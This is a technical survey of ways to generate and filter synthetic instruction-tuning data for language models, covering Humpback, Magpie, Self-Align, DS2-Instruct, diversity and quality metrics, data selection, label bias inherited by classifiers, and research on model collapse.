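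GPT-4, as judge, preferred the 65-billion-parameter Humpback to text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons. Guanaco, a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, scored 71.8%. Backtranslation has the advantage over distillation that it needs no stronger model, and comparisons with distilled models of the same size were mixed. The 33-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 89.0% and a Humpback of that size scored 79.8%, but the 65-billion-parameter airoboros scored 73.9%, well below the larger Humpback.

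Li and colleagues also estimated how quickly different datasets improve a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the number of examples grows. They fitted the curve

w = α log N + C

where w is the win rate against text-davinci-003, N is the number of examples and C is a constant. A larger α means that additional examples help more. It was 6.95 for the curated web data, 5.69 for a later version of the WizardLM data and 1.99 for Alpaca. A version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4 reached 5.40, which suggests that the original's weakness lay largely in its answers.

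Human-written answers have their own gaps. When Li and colleagues trained a model on the curated web pairs alone, it did no better than one trained on the human-written seed examples. The large gains came from combining the two. Humpback did badly on requests for unusual formats, such as pictures made of text characters, and seems to have learned little arithmetic. One question asked about a jogger who covers six miles in 45 minutes, an average speed of 8 miles per hour. A model trained only on the seed data answered 4 and Humpback answered 13.33, which Li and colleagues list as an improvement.

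### Prompting with an empty user turn

Chat models receive their input in a fixed layout, called a chat template, in which special markers show where each user or assistant turn begins and ends. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens a user's turn. Each model wrote a user request and ended the turn. A program then put the request into the complete template and sent it back to the same model for an answer. Because the requests are randomly sampled, repeating the process gives a different one each time, without any seed tasks.

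The requests look plausible because the model is continuing a familiar pattern, as GPT-3 does when it extends a list of tasks. During instruction tuning, a user's request always follows that opening marker, so the marker prompts the model to write a request, as seed tasks do in Self-Instruct.

This explanation is incomplete, because developers often tune a model to predict only the answers, not the users' words. Xu and colleagues report that the method works even then. They suspect the model implicitly memorises what requests tend to look like, but leave the question to future research.

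*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) supports the idea of memorisation. It prompts OLMo 2, a model whose tuning data is public, with markers from its chat template. An embedding search of the tuning data shows that many of the outputs are exact or very close copies of training examples. Some of Magpie's requests may therefore look realistic because they repeat requests from the tuning data. Outsiders can't check this for Llama 3 because Meta keeps its tuning data private. If Magpie's requests do repeat the tuning data, then the memorised examples act as its seeds, and the generated requests will have much the same mix of topics as the original data.

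Xu and colleagues used Magpie to generate 3 million examples with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model at 12 cents per thousand, and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter model at $1.10 per thousand. Alpaca's data cost up to about $10 per thousand. They then trained the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on various datasets and compared the results with Meta's chat model of the same size. The win rates below come from a GPT-4 judge and are adjusted for its preference for longer answers.

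| Training data | Examples | Win rate against Meta's chat model | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct method, with the 8-billion-parameter chat model as generator | 100,000 | 17.9% | Not reported |
| WildChat, real users' conversations with GPT models | 652,000 | 34.9% | 48.8 |
| Magpie, 8-billion-parameter generator, filtered | 300,000 | 49.3% | 52.2 |
| Magpie, 70-billion-parameter generator, filtered | 300,000 | 52.1% | 47.9 |
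| Meta's own tuning | More than 10 million | 50% | 71.7 |

Training on 300,000 Magpie examples matched Meta's much larger effort, which also included training on preferences between answers. This is less surprising given that the models produced by that effort wrote the Magpie answers, so the student was copying the end result. The Self-Instruct data in the first row came from the same generator as the Magpie data in the third row. The Self-Instruct dataset is smaller, but the far lower win rate of the model trained on it suggests that requests written after an empty user turn make better training data than requests that imitate seed tasks.

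The student did not match Meta's model at mathematics. More than half of the requests are for information, and few require reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore added a system prompt, a message placed before the conversation, that described the model as a mathematics assistant so that it would generate mathematical requests. Adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the student's GSM8K score from 47.9 to 63.1, still well below the 71.7 scored by Meta's model.

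### Steering answers with written principles

None of these methods gives the generator guidance on how an assistant should behave. When asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, an Alpaca model listed phishing, malware and stolen passwords. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* to show what they wanted to change. Their model, Dromedary, refused the request and explained that such access is illegal. They trained it with Self-Align, a four-stage method that uses fewer than 300 lines of human writing and no help from a tuned model.

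In the first, an untuned 65-billion-parameter LLaMA generates requests from the usual 175 seeds. To get harder requests, Sun and colleagues also wrote 20 descriptions of questions that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer or may get wrong, such as those that require legal expertise or real-time information. LLaMA suggests topics for each type, such as "water", and then writes questions of that type about those topics. This produced about 99,000 requests in addition to 268,000 from ordinary Self-Instruct.

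LLaMA then answers the requests with 16 written principles and five worked examples in its prompt. One principle is to discourage illegal or harmful activity, and another concerns knowledge that may be out of date. The worked examples include "internal thoughts" that identify the relevant principles before the answer. For a question about who is president of the United States in 2025, the thoughts state that the model's knowledge ends in 2021 and cite the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. The answer then states this limit and gives what information it can.

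In the third stage, Sun and colleagues trained the original LLaMA on about 259,000 of these requests and answers, leaving out the principles, examples and thoughts. The model learned to answer the same way without them, which saves about 1,800 tokens in every prompt. It also scored higher on their benchmarks than the model that still had the principles in its prompt.

The trained model's answers were often too short, so in the last stage Sun and colleagues prompted it to write at length and trained LLaMA on the longer answers. This lowered some scores, an effect they call a "verbose tax". In a test of choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers, accuracy rose from 77% for untuned LLaMA to 85% after the third stage, then fell to 83% after the fourth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the longer answers were both truthful and informative 61%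 of the time, up from 57%, but were truthful slightly less often.

GPT-4 rated the final model above text-davinci-003 and Alpaca, and below ChatGPT and Vicuna. The principles worked better for refusing harmful requests than for preventing false statements, since a model told to be accurate can still lack the knowledge to comply. Sun and colleagues observed that Dromedary sometimes invented information even though its principles prohibited this. They did not test which of the 16 principles made a difference.

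### Aiming at a specialist field

General methods produce few questions about specialized fields such as portfolio management or pathology, and experts who could write seed examples are expensive. *DS2-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) starts from only a short description of the task, such as answering questions from medical board examinations. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a tuned model from Alibaba, generates all the data.

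The model first lists 50 keywords for the field. Then, in each of 100 rounds, it receives a random sample of the keywords so far and suggests five more basic concepts and five more advanced ones. A search engine also finds relevant passages in a collection of research papers, legal texts, encyclopaedia articles and other documents, and the model extracts any terms missing from the list.

Next, the model writes questions about single keywords and pairs of them at different levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of thinking skills from educational research. The levels run from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. In logic, for example, a "remembering" question asks for the definition of satisfiability. An "applying" question gives the premises that if a system is secure then its data is protected, and that the data is not protected, and asks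 what follows.

Finally, the model answers each question five times. The question stays in the dataset only if at least three of the answers agree, and the majority answer becomes the training answer. The researchers reason that a model is unlikely to repeat the same wrong answer, so disagreement suggests that the question is badly written. A wrong answer that the model gives consistently will still get through.

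One of the researchers audited a random sample of 500 examples, with these results for the two benchmarks reported, GSM8K and the medical examination set MedQA:

| Share judged valid | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 96.83% | 92.42% |
| Answer | 91.26% | 94.89% |
| Fit with the field | 94.91% | 90.87% |

An example is useful only if both its instruction and its answer are valid. Between 9% and 12% of the GSM8K examples and between 8% and 13% of the MedQA examples fail this test, depending on how many have both faults. That is a good result for data with no human-written seeds, but the examples were judged by a single annotator who had helped design the method. The sample for each benchmark must also have been smaller than 500, since 500 items can't produce these percentages.

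The researchers trained three smaller models on 6,000 examples for each of seven benchmarks. Average scores rose from 9.7% to 37.8% for Mistral-7B, from 14.3% to 42.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 48.9% to 55.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two increases are weak evidence that the models gained specialist knowledge. Before training, Mistral scored 4.6% on multiple-choice finance questions, far below chance, so it must often have failed to answer in the required form.

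Qwen could already answer in that form, so its results are a better guide. It gained about 11 points on both competition mathematics and logical reasoning, but less than 3 on MedQA and almost nothing on graduate-level science. Every student had a higher average score with DS2-Instruct than with three other ways of generating data with the same generator, including Self-Instruct with seeds from the relevant field. For Qwen, the lead over the best of these was about 2 points. DS2-Instruct seems to provide useful practice in reasoning, but to add much less in fields where the student mainly lacks facts.

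### The six methods compared

| Method | Human input | Source of the answers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 175 seed tasks | text-davinci-003 | Fluent answers that state false facts |
| Evol-Instruct | An existing set of instructions and six rewriting prompts | ChatGPT | Harder questions with unchecked answers |
| Instruction backtranslation | 3,200 instructions with answers | People, through text on the web | Passages that don't quite answer the generated instruction |
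| Magpie | None directly, but the generator's tuning data serves as hidden seeds | The tuned model that wrote the request | Too few reasoning tasks, and possible copies of tuning data |
| Self-Align | 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples | An untuned model prompted with the principles | Invented information that breaks the principles |
| DS2-Instruct | A description of the task | The majority of five answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Errors that the generator makes consistently |

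## How accurate and how varied is the generated data?

Nearly half of the examples checked in the two 2022 datasets had something wrong with them. Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 200 instructions from the Self-Instruct data, with one instance each, and one of the researchers checked every part. Honovich and colleagues examined 200 random examples from Unnatural Instructions.

| Share of examples | Self-Instruct | Unnatural Instructions |
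|---|---|---|
| Instruction describes a valid task | 92% | 95.5% |
| Input suits the instruction | 79% | 78% |
| Whole example is correct | 54% | 56.5% |

Errors were most common in the outputs. Only 58% of the Self-Instruct outputs were correct. In Unnatural Instructions, 43 of the 200 examples failed because of a wrong output, 35 because the input didn't match the task, and 9 because the instruction made no sense.

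When the instruction and input were both sound, the answer was correct 72% of the time in Unnatural Instructions and between 68% and 76% of the time in Self-Instruct. The similarity is surprising, because a tuned model wrote the answers in Unnatural Instructions and an untuned one wrote those in Self-Instruct. But each team graded its own data by its own standards, and a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Some of the grades are also debatable. For example, Honovich and colleagues marked "False" as incorrect when the question was whether Santa Claus lives at the North Pole.

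Generators have improved since then. The audit of DS2-Instruct, from 2026, found roughly nine in ten examples valid.

### Why flawed examples still helped

Both teams argue that a wrong example can still teach something. Wang and colleagues found that most of the faulty examples were in the right format or partly correct. A wrong answer to a true-or-false question is still a single word, so a model trained on it learns to give one word and stop, which untuned GPT-3 failed to do. Learning the format could explain much of GPT-3's improvement. Its results on the academic tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions also suggest this, because the gains levelled off after only a few hundred generated instructions, which is very little data for learning new skills.

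Format can't explain everything, though, because the share of top-rated responses rose by 10 percentage points after InstructGPT-003 rewrote the outputs. Most of the old outputs already had the right format, so the new content probably made much of the difference. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correctness, because a stronger model's answers are also likely to be clearer and more complete, and nobody audited the rewritten ones. Format probably produced most of the first large gain, with better answers then adding to it.

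Adding more data of the same quality helped less. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on different-sized subsets of the generated data and rated each model's responses to their 252 practical instructions. The ratings improved with more data but almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions, so the remaining 36,000 added little.

Honovich and colleagues found no such plateau when they trained T5 on between 250 and 64,000 examples. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling added about the same amount. The two results are closer than they look, because going from 32,000 to 64,000 examples helped only about as much as going from 250 to 500. T5 may also have had more left to learn, because it was a smaller model training on a stronger model's answers, while GPT-3 was training on its own.

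### Counting different tasks

Variety should matter if adding similar examples helps little, but it is hard to measure. Wang and colleagues used a parser to find each instruction's main verb and its direct object, such as "write" and "letter". The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered only 14% of the instructions, which suggests a wide range of tasks.

However, the parser found a verb and object in only 26,559 of the 52,445 instructions. It found none in questions such as "Which of these statements are true?" or in many longer sentences. The 14% figure is therefore low partly because the method can't count these instructions. Like ROUGE-L, verb-noun pairs can also make two wordings of the same task look different, and they put a letter to a landlord and a letter from a cat in the same category.

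Honovich and colleagues sorted their 200 audited examples by hand and found 117 types of task, of which 85 appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next example would be a new type was therefore 85/200, or about 43%, using the standard Good–Turing formula. This estimate depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Here, arithmetic, geometry and general mathematical puzzles counted as three types.

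Unnatural Instructions also compares the inputs of 10,000 random pairs of examples, using a similarity score based on embeddings. Pairs from its dataset were less alike than pairs from the human-made Super-NaturalInstructions, which is a good result for a dataset that grew from 15 examples. But copying barely changes an average over random pairs. If someone copied each of 1,000 examples ten times, fewer than one random pair in a thousand would be identical.

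The Vendi Score handles copies better. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, use it in a framework for checking generated test sets. For m texts, they put the similarity of every pair into a table K, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones, and calculate

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

where the λ are the eigenvalues of K/m. The score acts as an effective number of distinct texts. Four unrelated texts score 4, four identical ones score 1, and two unrelated texts that each appear twice score 2. But four unrelated pieces of nonsense would also score 4, since nothing in the formula depends on whether a text is any good.

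### Comparing the data with a reference set

One way to rule out nonsense is to compare the generated texts with a set of good ones. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, published in July, turn every text into an embedding and calculate two scores:

fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

N is the average distance from a generated text to the nearest reference text. W is the smallest average distance possible when the generated texts are matched to all the reference texts in the right proportions. Dividing by κ, the average distance between two randomly drawn reference texts, puts the scores on a common scale.

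Suppose the reference set has two problems, one about speed and one about prices, and the distance between them is 1. Drawing two at random, with repeats allowed, gives κ = 0.5. If every generated problem is identical to the one about speed, then N = 0 and fidelity is 1. Half of the generated problems would have to move a distance of 1 to cover the reference set, so W = 0.5 and diversity is exp(−1), or 0.37. A generated set split evenly between the two problems would score 1 on both fidelity and diversity.

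To test the scores, the researchers made seven datasets of about equal size from the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. GPT-4.1 wrote 999 variations on each of about seven problems for the least varied dataset, and nine variations on each of about 740 problems for the most varied. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. The reference set contained one variation on every training problem in GSM8K. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K's test questions.

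The model's accuracy correlated strongly with the diversity score (0.973). Its correlation with fidelity was −0.67, which was not statistically significant. The model trained on the reference set did better than one trained on the original human-written problems.

This is good evidence that variety matters when the amount of data is fixed. It is weaker evidence for the score, because the seven datasets differed by design only in how many original problems they started from, and counting those problems might have predicted accuracy just as well. The method also needs a reference set, which a developer starting from nothing doesn't have. It is a poor check on correctness, since a solution with one wrong number has nearly the same embedding as the right solution.

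### Keeping only some of the examples

Developers can also generate too much data and train on a selection. Lei and colleagues select programming examples by how well the answer predicts the question. They measure this with perplexity (PPL), which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. For a question Q and answer A, their score is

log PPL(Q) − log PPL(Q | A)

A high score means that the question is much easier for the model to predict when it has the answer. Very high scores turned out to be a bad sign. One question asked how to convert a "gritty sulla matrix", which doesn't exist, and it scored 3.37 because the answer repeated the invented words. The question "Hi!", followed by a garbled offer of help with Python, scored −0.13. Training on the top or bottom quarter of the examples gave worse results than training on a quarter from nearer the middle.

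Their full method, QAQ, compares each example with others whose questions are about equally predictable. It ranks them once with a strong model and once with a weak one, then keeps the quarter that the strong model ranks highest relative to the weak one. Lei and colleagues reason that these examples are sound but not trivial. They tested the method on two sets of generated code examples and one of mathematics:

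| Training data | WarriorCoder: HumanEval+ | WarriorCoder: MBPP+ | Magpie code: HumanEval+ | Magpie code: MBPP+ | Mathematics: MATH-500 | Mathematics: GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 72.6 | 59.5 | 66.5 | 53.2 | 90.6 | 42.4 |
| Quarter chosen by QAQ | 72.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 56.3 | 91.6 | 39.9 |
| Random quarter | 69.5 | 57.7 | 65.2 | 53.2 | 87.8 | 33.3 |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test programming, MATH-500 tests competition mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science. The selected quarter roughly matched the full data in all three cases. For code, though, the selection itself may have contributed little, since a random quarter of the Magpie data did nearly as well as the full set. The results come from single training runs, and HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so each problem is worth 0.6 points. The evidence for selection is stronger in mathematics,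 where the random quarter scored 9 points lower than the full data on GPQA-Diamond.

It is also unclear why QAQ works. When Lei and colleagues reversed the rule on WarriorCoder and kept the examples the weak model ranked higher, the student scored 62.4 on MBPP+, better than with QAQ or with all the data, although it did worse on HumanEval+. QAQ also worked about as well when they replaced the weak model with one better at code than the strong model.

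In *CROWDSELECT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep far fewer examples, only 1,000 out of 100,000. In their source data, 19 models answered each instruction and three reward models scored the answers. They favour instructions that most models answer badly, instructions on which the scores vary widely, and instructions on which larger models beat smaller ones from the same family. To preserve variety, they cluster the instructions by embedding and take an equal number from each cluster. The student model trains on the highest-scoring answer to each selected instruction.

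They compared several ways of choosing the 1,000 examples, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model as the student. DeepSeek-V3 judged the student's answers on two tests. On Arena-Hard, it compared them with an untuned model's answers, and on MT-Bench, it scored them from 1 to 10.

| Training examples | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 6.20 |
| Random | 74.8 | 6.36 |
| Random, spread over 10 clusters | 80.9 | 6.44 |
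| Random, spread over 30 clusters | 83.2 | 6.72 |
| CrowdSelect | 85.5 | 7.10 |

Choosing instructions at random, evenly across the clusters, produced more than half of CrowdSelect's advantage on Arena-Hard and up to half on MT-Bench. This is a good first step for anyone who doesn't have 19 models' answers to every instruction. The more elaborate scores improved the results further, at least as rated by the model judge.

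### Getting more variety from the generator

Selection can only choose from what the generator has written. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (September 2026), Tripto, Zhang and colleagues tested ways to make the output itself more varied. They had 35 models from nine providers write comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos and compared these with about 1.1 million human comments from 2018 and 2019, before AI-written comments were common.

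Human comments varied more in meaning than any of the generated ones. Among the generated comments, meaning varied most when the researchers assigned each model an aspect to write about, such as a phone's technical details or a joke that fans share. This worked about as well with one model as with around 15. Using several models without aspects helped less, and changing one model's sampling settings, such as its randomness, made almost no difference. For tone, which included humour, sentiment and sarcasm, several models without aspects came closest to the human range, but assigning aspects brought the proportions of each tone closer to the human ones.

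Adding models helped a lot at first and then less and less. Models from the same provider wrote more alike than models from different providers. As the number of comments per video grew, variety fell faster for models than for people, so a small sample can make generated data look more varied than it is.

Tripto and colleagues had extracted the aspects from human comments on the same videos, which helped the models considerably. When a model worked out the aspects itself for newer videos, the gap between generated and human comments stayed about the same. It is less clear that the added variety improves training. An emotion classifier scored 0.63 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after training on one model's comments, and 0.64 after training on either human comments or comments from several models with aspects. Combining human and generated comments gave the best score, 0.66.

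For instruction data, the most recent comparison is Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026), in *Invent a Dataset*, published in October. They had six systems generate up to 20,000 examples from a short description of each dataset. The system that came out ahead, Invent, is their own: all five authors work for Adaption, the company that makes it. Its prompts were the most varied by an embedding-based score, and its lead over the next-best system grew from 17% at 2,000 examples to 37% at 20,000. These are the results for five of the systems at 5,000 examples, with a model judge giving the marks out of 10:

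| Generator | Quality | Relevance to the request | Exact duplicate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent | 7.90 | 7.47 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.76 | 8.86 | 7.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 6.73 | 8.66 | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.26 | 7.51 | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.13 | 7.11 | 10.4% |

Invent ranked only in the middle on relevance, so some of its extra variety may come from straying from the request. The quality score also rewards elaborate prompts. For a medical dataset, DeepSeek's model generated a question about how the drug digoxin works, while Invent generated a case of a 62-year-old with a history of asbestos exposure and a request to compare two possible diagnoses. The second prompt should score higher, but a dataset might well need both kinds.

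The comparison also favored Invent. Singh and colleagues gave the other models the same description repeatedly, with reasoning switched off. When the models wrote one example per request, variety fell almost to zero, so they were allowed to write as many per request as would fit. Even Self-Instruct changed the tasks in its prompt each time, and any careful user would at least delete exact duplicates. The low variety of the other systems is therefore partly due to how Singh and colleagues used them.

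They then trained three models on 20,000 medical examples from each of five generators and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank the answers to the company's own test questions. The version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on Invent's data came first on 54% of questions, the untuned model on 25%, and the version trained on Claude's data on 9%. The version of Gemma-4-31B trained on Invent's data also came first most often. With Qwen3.5-9B, which was already a good model, the untuned version came first on 44% of questions and the version trained on Invent's data, the best of the five datasets, on 38%.

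### Generated test sets

Errors do more harm in a test than in training data. A model can learn from a dataset with some wrong answers, but an error in a test's answer key can cause a correct response to be marked as a failure. Developers increasingly generate tests for agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search or booking service) because real usage records may be private or too few.

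SynAE, the framework from May 2026 that uses the Vendi Score, checks such tests for validity as well as fidelity and diversity. A test item is valid if its tool calls and final output accomplish the task. An item can closely resemble real ones but be invalid because it calls a tool that doesn't exist.

Measures of overlap with real data can completely miss answers that don't match their requests. Suppose someone shuffles the answer keys in a real test set, so that a request for museums in Austin gets the tool calls for booking a flight. Almost every item would be useless, but the set would still contain the same requests, the same tools in the same proportions and the same sequences of calls. Every SynAE measure that compares requests with requests or tool calls with tool calls would therefore give a perfect score, and the Vendi Scores wouldn't change.

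SynAE would catch the shuffling in two ways. It uses a model judge, or fixed rules if the developer supplies them, to check whether each item's tool calls and output match its instructions. It can also run agents on the real and generated tests and compare their success rates and rankings. In experiments based on three existing agent benchmarks, Wang, Maddi and colleagues found that no single measure was enough to establish a generated test's quality.

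## What errors and traits does a student inherit from generated data?

Checking examples one at a time cannot reveal what a dataset leaves out. A generator can write thousands of valid examples and still omit unusual requests, so the data gives the student no training on them. Students can also learn a generator's systematic mistakes, and in some experiments they have picked up its preferences even though no example mentioned them.

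### Rare cases and social bias

Rare content disappears from generated data partly by chance. If a generator writes a certain kind of request with probability q, a dataset of M independent samples contains no such requests with probability (1 − q)^M. A dataset of 50,000 samples has about a 37% chance of omitting a kind of request that comes up once in 50,000 samples on average.

Sampling settings can make this much worse. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to "he" and 30% to "she" as the next word in a sentence about an engineer. Greedy decoding always picks "he". So does nucleus sampling with p = 0.5, the setting Self-Instruct used for its instructions, because "he" alone covers more than half of the probability. The generated data then contains only "he" in this context, and the student learns to write "he" every time.

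Wang and colleagues listed both problems among Self-Instruct's limitations. They expected most of the gains on tasks common in pretraining text and thought the method might be brittle for uncommon or creative instructions. They also worried that repeating the process could amplify stereotypes and slurs, since generated tasks return to the pool and appear in later prompts. They didn't measure either effect. Better evidence comes from classification, where researchers can count the errors in each class.

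### Classifiers trained on model-made labels

A cheap way to sort a large collection of texts into categories is to have a language model label a few thousand of them and then train a much smaller classifier on those labels. Lu and Smith (2025) tested this on four datasets in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*. They trained the small classifier, RoBERTa, on labels from either people or Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

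The table gives averages over five training runs. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure calculated for each class and then averaged, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Training labels | Film reviews, accuracy | Product types, accuracy | Political stance, accuracy | Political stance, macro-F1 | Hate speech, accuracy | Hate speech, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.8 | 96.3 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 91.1 | 75.2 |
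| 3-billion-parameter model | 93.3 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 41.9 | 86.9 | 65.2 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 93.0 | 92.7 | 71.5 | 60.6 | 83.9 | 56.5 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, entropy filtering | 93.3 | 91.8 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 81.6 | 61.4 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, ensemble | 93.5 | 95.1 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 89.2 | 74.1 |

Training a classifier on model-made labels barely reduced its performance on film reviews, which are easy to sort into positive and negative. On political stance and hate speech, where some classes are rare, macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy. Lu and Smith examined the errors and found that the labelling model did badly on the rare classes, and the classifier trained on its labels then did badly on them too.

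They explain why more data of this kind doesn't solve the problem by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. P is the true distribution of labels for each text, P_S is the labelling model's, and P̂ is the classifier's. More examples help the classifier match the labelling model, which reduces the second term, but they don't affect the first, so performance levels off early. Random mistakes would mostly average out, but a labelling model that regularly mistakes one class for another teaches the classifier to do the same.

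Lu and Smith tried two remedies that replace some of the model's labels with human ones. Entropy filtering replaces the labels the model was least certain about. The ensemble method has the model label each text several times with different examples in the prompt, then replaces the labels on which its answers disagree. Lu and Smith say the remedies close only 60% to 75% of the accuracy gap with human labels, but their detailed results differ. The ensemble closed 57% to 84% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Entropy filtering lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, probably because the model was confident about many of its mistakes.

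The ensemble also made training more stable in most cases, although Lu and Smith say otherwise in their introduction. With human labels, all five classifiers gave the same answer on 82% of the political texts. This fell to 30% with the 7-billion-parameter model's labels and returned to 82% with the ensemble's. The ensemble is a good remedy for anyone who can pay for the extra labelling. The labelling models were small even for 2025. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the classifier would still inherit any systematic ones.

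### Repeated training on generated data

Losses can build up if each model's output becomes the next model's training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

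The simplest example uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ₀². In each round, draw n numbers from the current distribution, estimate their mean and variance, and use those estimates to define the next distribution. With the usual unbiased estimate, which divides by n − 1, the variance changes as follows:

σ²ₖ₊₁ = σ²ₖ × Rₖ

Here Rₖ is a random factor with an average of 1. The variance averaged over many runs stays at σ₀² in every round, but in almost every individual run the variance shrinks towards zero.

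This happens because the factors multiply. If R is 0.5 in one round and 1.5 in the next, the average is 1 but the product is only 0.75. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log σ²ₖ = log σ₀² + log R₀ + log R₁ + … + log Rₖ₋₁

The average of log R is below zero, about −1/(n − 1) when n is large, so the sum of the log R values keeps falling and the variance approaches zero. A few runs with enormous variances keep the average variance across runs constant. With 100 samples per round, the standard deviation in a typical run halves after about 140 rounds. With 10,000 samples, this takes about 14,000 rounds.

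Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to n. For a model that reproduces the word frequencies in its training data, they also show that a word occurring λ times in the original text has at least a 1 − exp(−λ/k) chance of surviving k rounds. A word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive ten rounds, but for a word that occurs once, this lower bound is only about 10%. In these simple models, rare items can disappear within a few rounds even though total collapse is slow.

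Real language models add errors of their own because they never fit their training data perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the articles, producing a dataset of the same size to train the next model. After several generations with no original text in the training data, perplexity on real articles had risen by 20 to 28 points from 34. One ninth-generation model continued a passage on church architecture with a list of jackrabbits that had different-coloured tails.

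When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The experiment may exaggerate how much variety is lost without that data, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Later models produced more of the text that was likely under the first model, but they also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated, so new errors were accumulating too.

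### Adding to real data instead of replacing it

In these experiments, each generation's output replaces most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic, since old web pages don't vanish when a new model appears. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose from round to round when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, though this doesn't affect the comparison.

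The second method also gives later models more data, so the researchers tested a growing dataset that contained only the latest model's output. Error still rose, but more slowly. Keeping the original stories and having more data therefore both mattered.

They also proved the result for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship with d input variables. Each round adds T data points whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². After n rounds, the expected error is:

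replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, error is 100 times its initial level if data is replaced and 1.63 times if it accumulates. The difference arises because the data from round i makes up 1/i of the dataset when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fitted model 1/i as much as it would if data were replaced, and squaring the shift gives 1/i².

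The result was less clear for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, error continued to rise slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared. A model can therefore lose rare content even when its average error is limited.

### The model collapse debate in 2026

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one earlier experiment with generated images, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against collapse because error had stopped rising.

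Whether accumulating data avoids collapse also depends on the comparison. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a much larger error than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression example meets that definition. If all the added data were real, error would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data, whereas with generated data it settles at 1.64 times its initial level. Accumulating data keeps the error from growing indefinitely, but in this example the generated data never improves the model.

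Some recent papers are still very pessimistic. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, state that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The more reassuring theory also has limits, since existing proofs of stability typically assume simple families of models and continued access to a growing supply of real data, according to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026).

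Large experiments are more encouraging, at least for a single round of training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. When the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. This makes it hard to treat 0.1% as a practical danger level.

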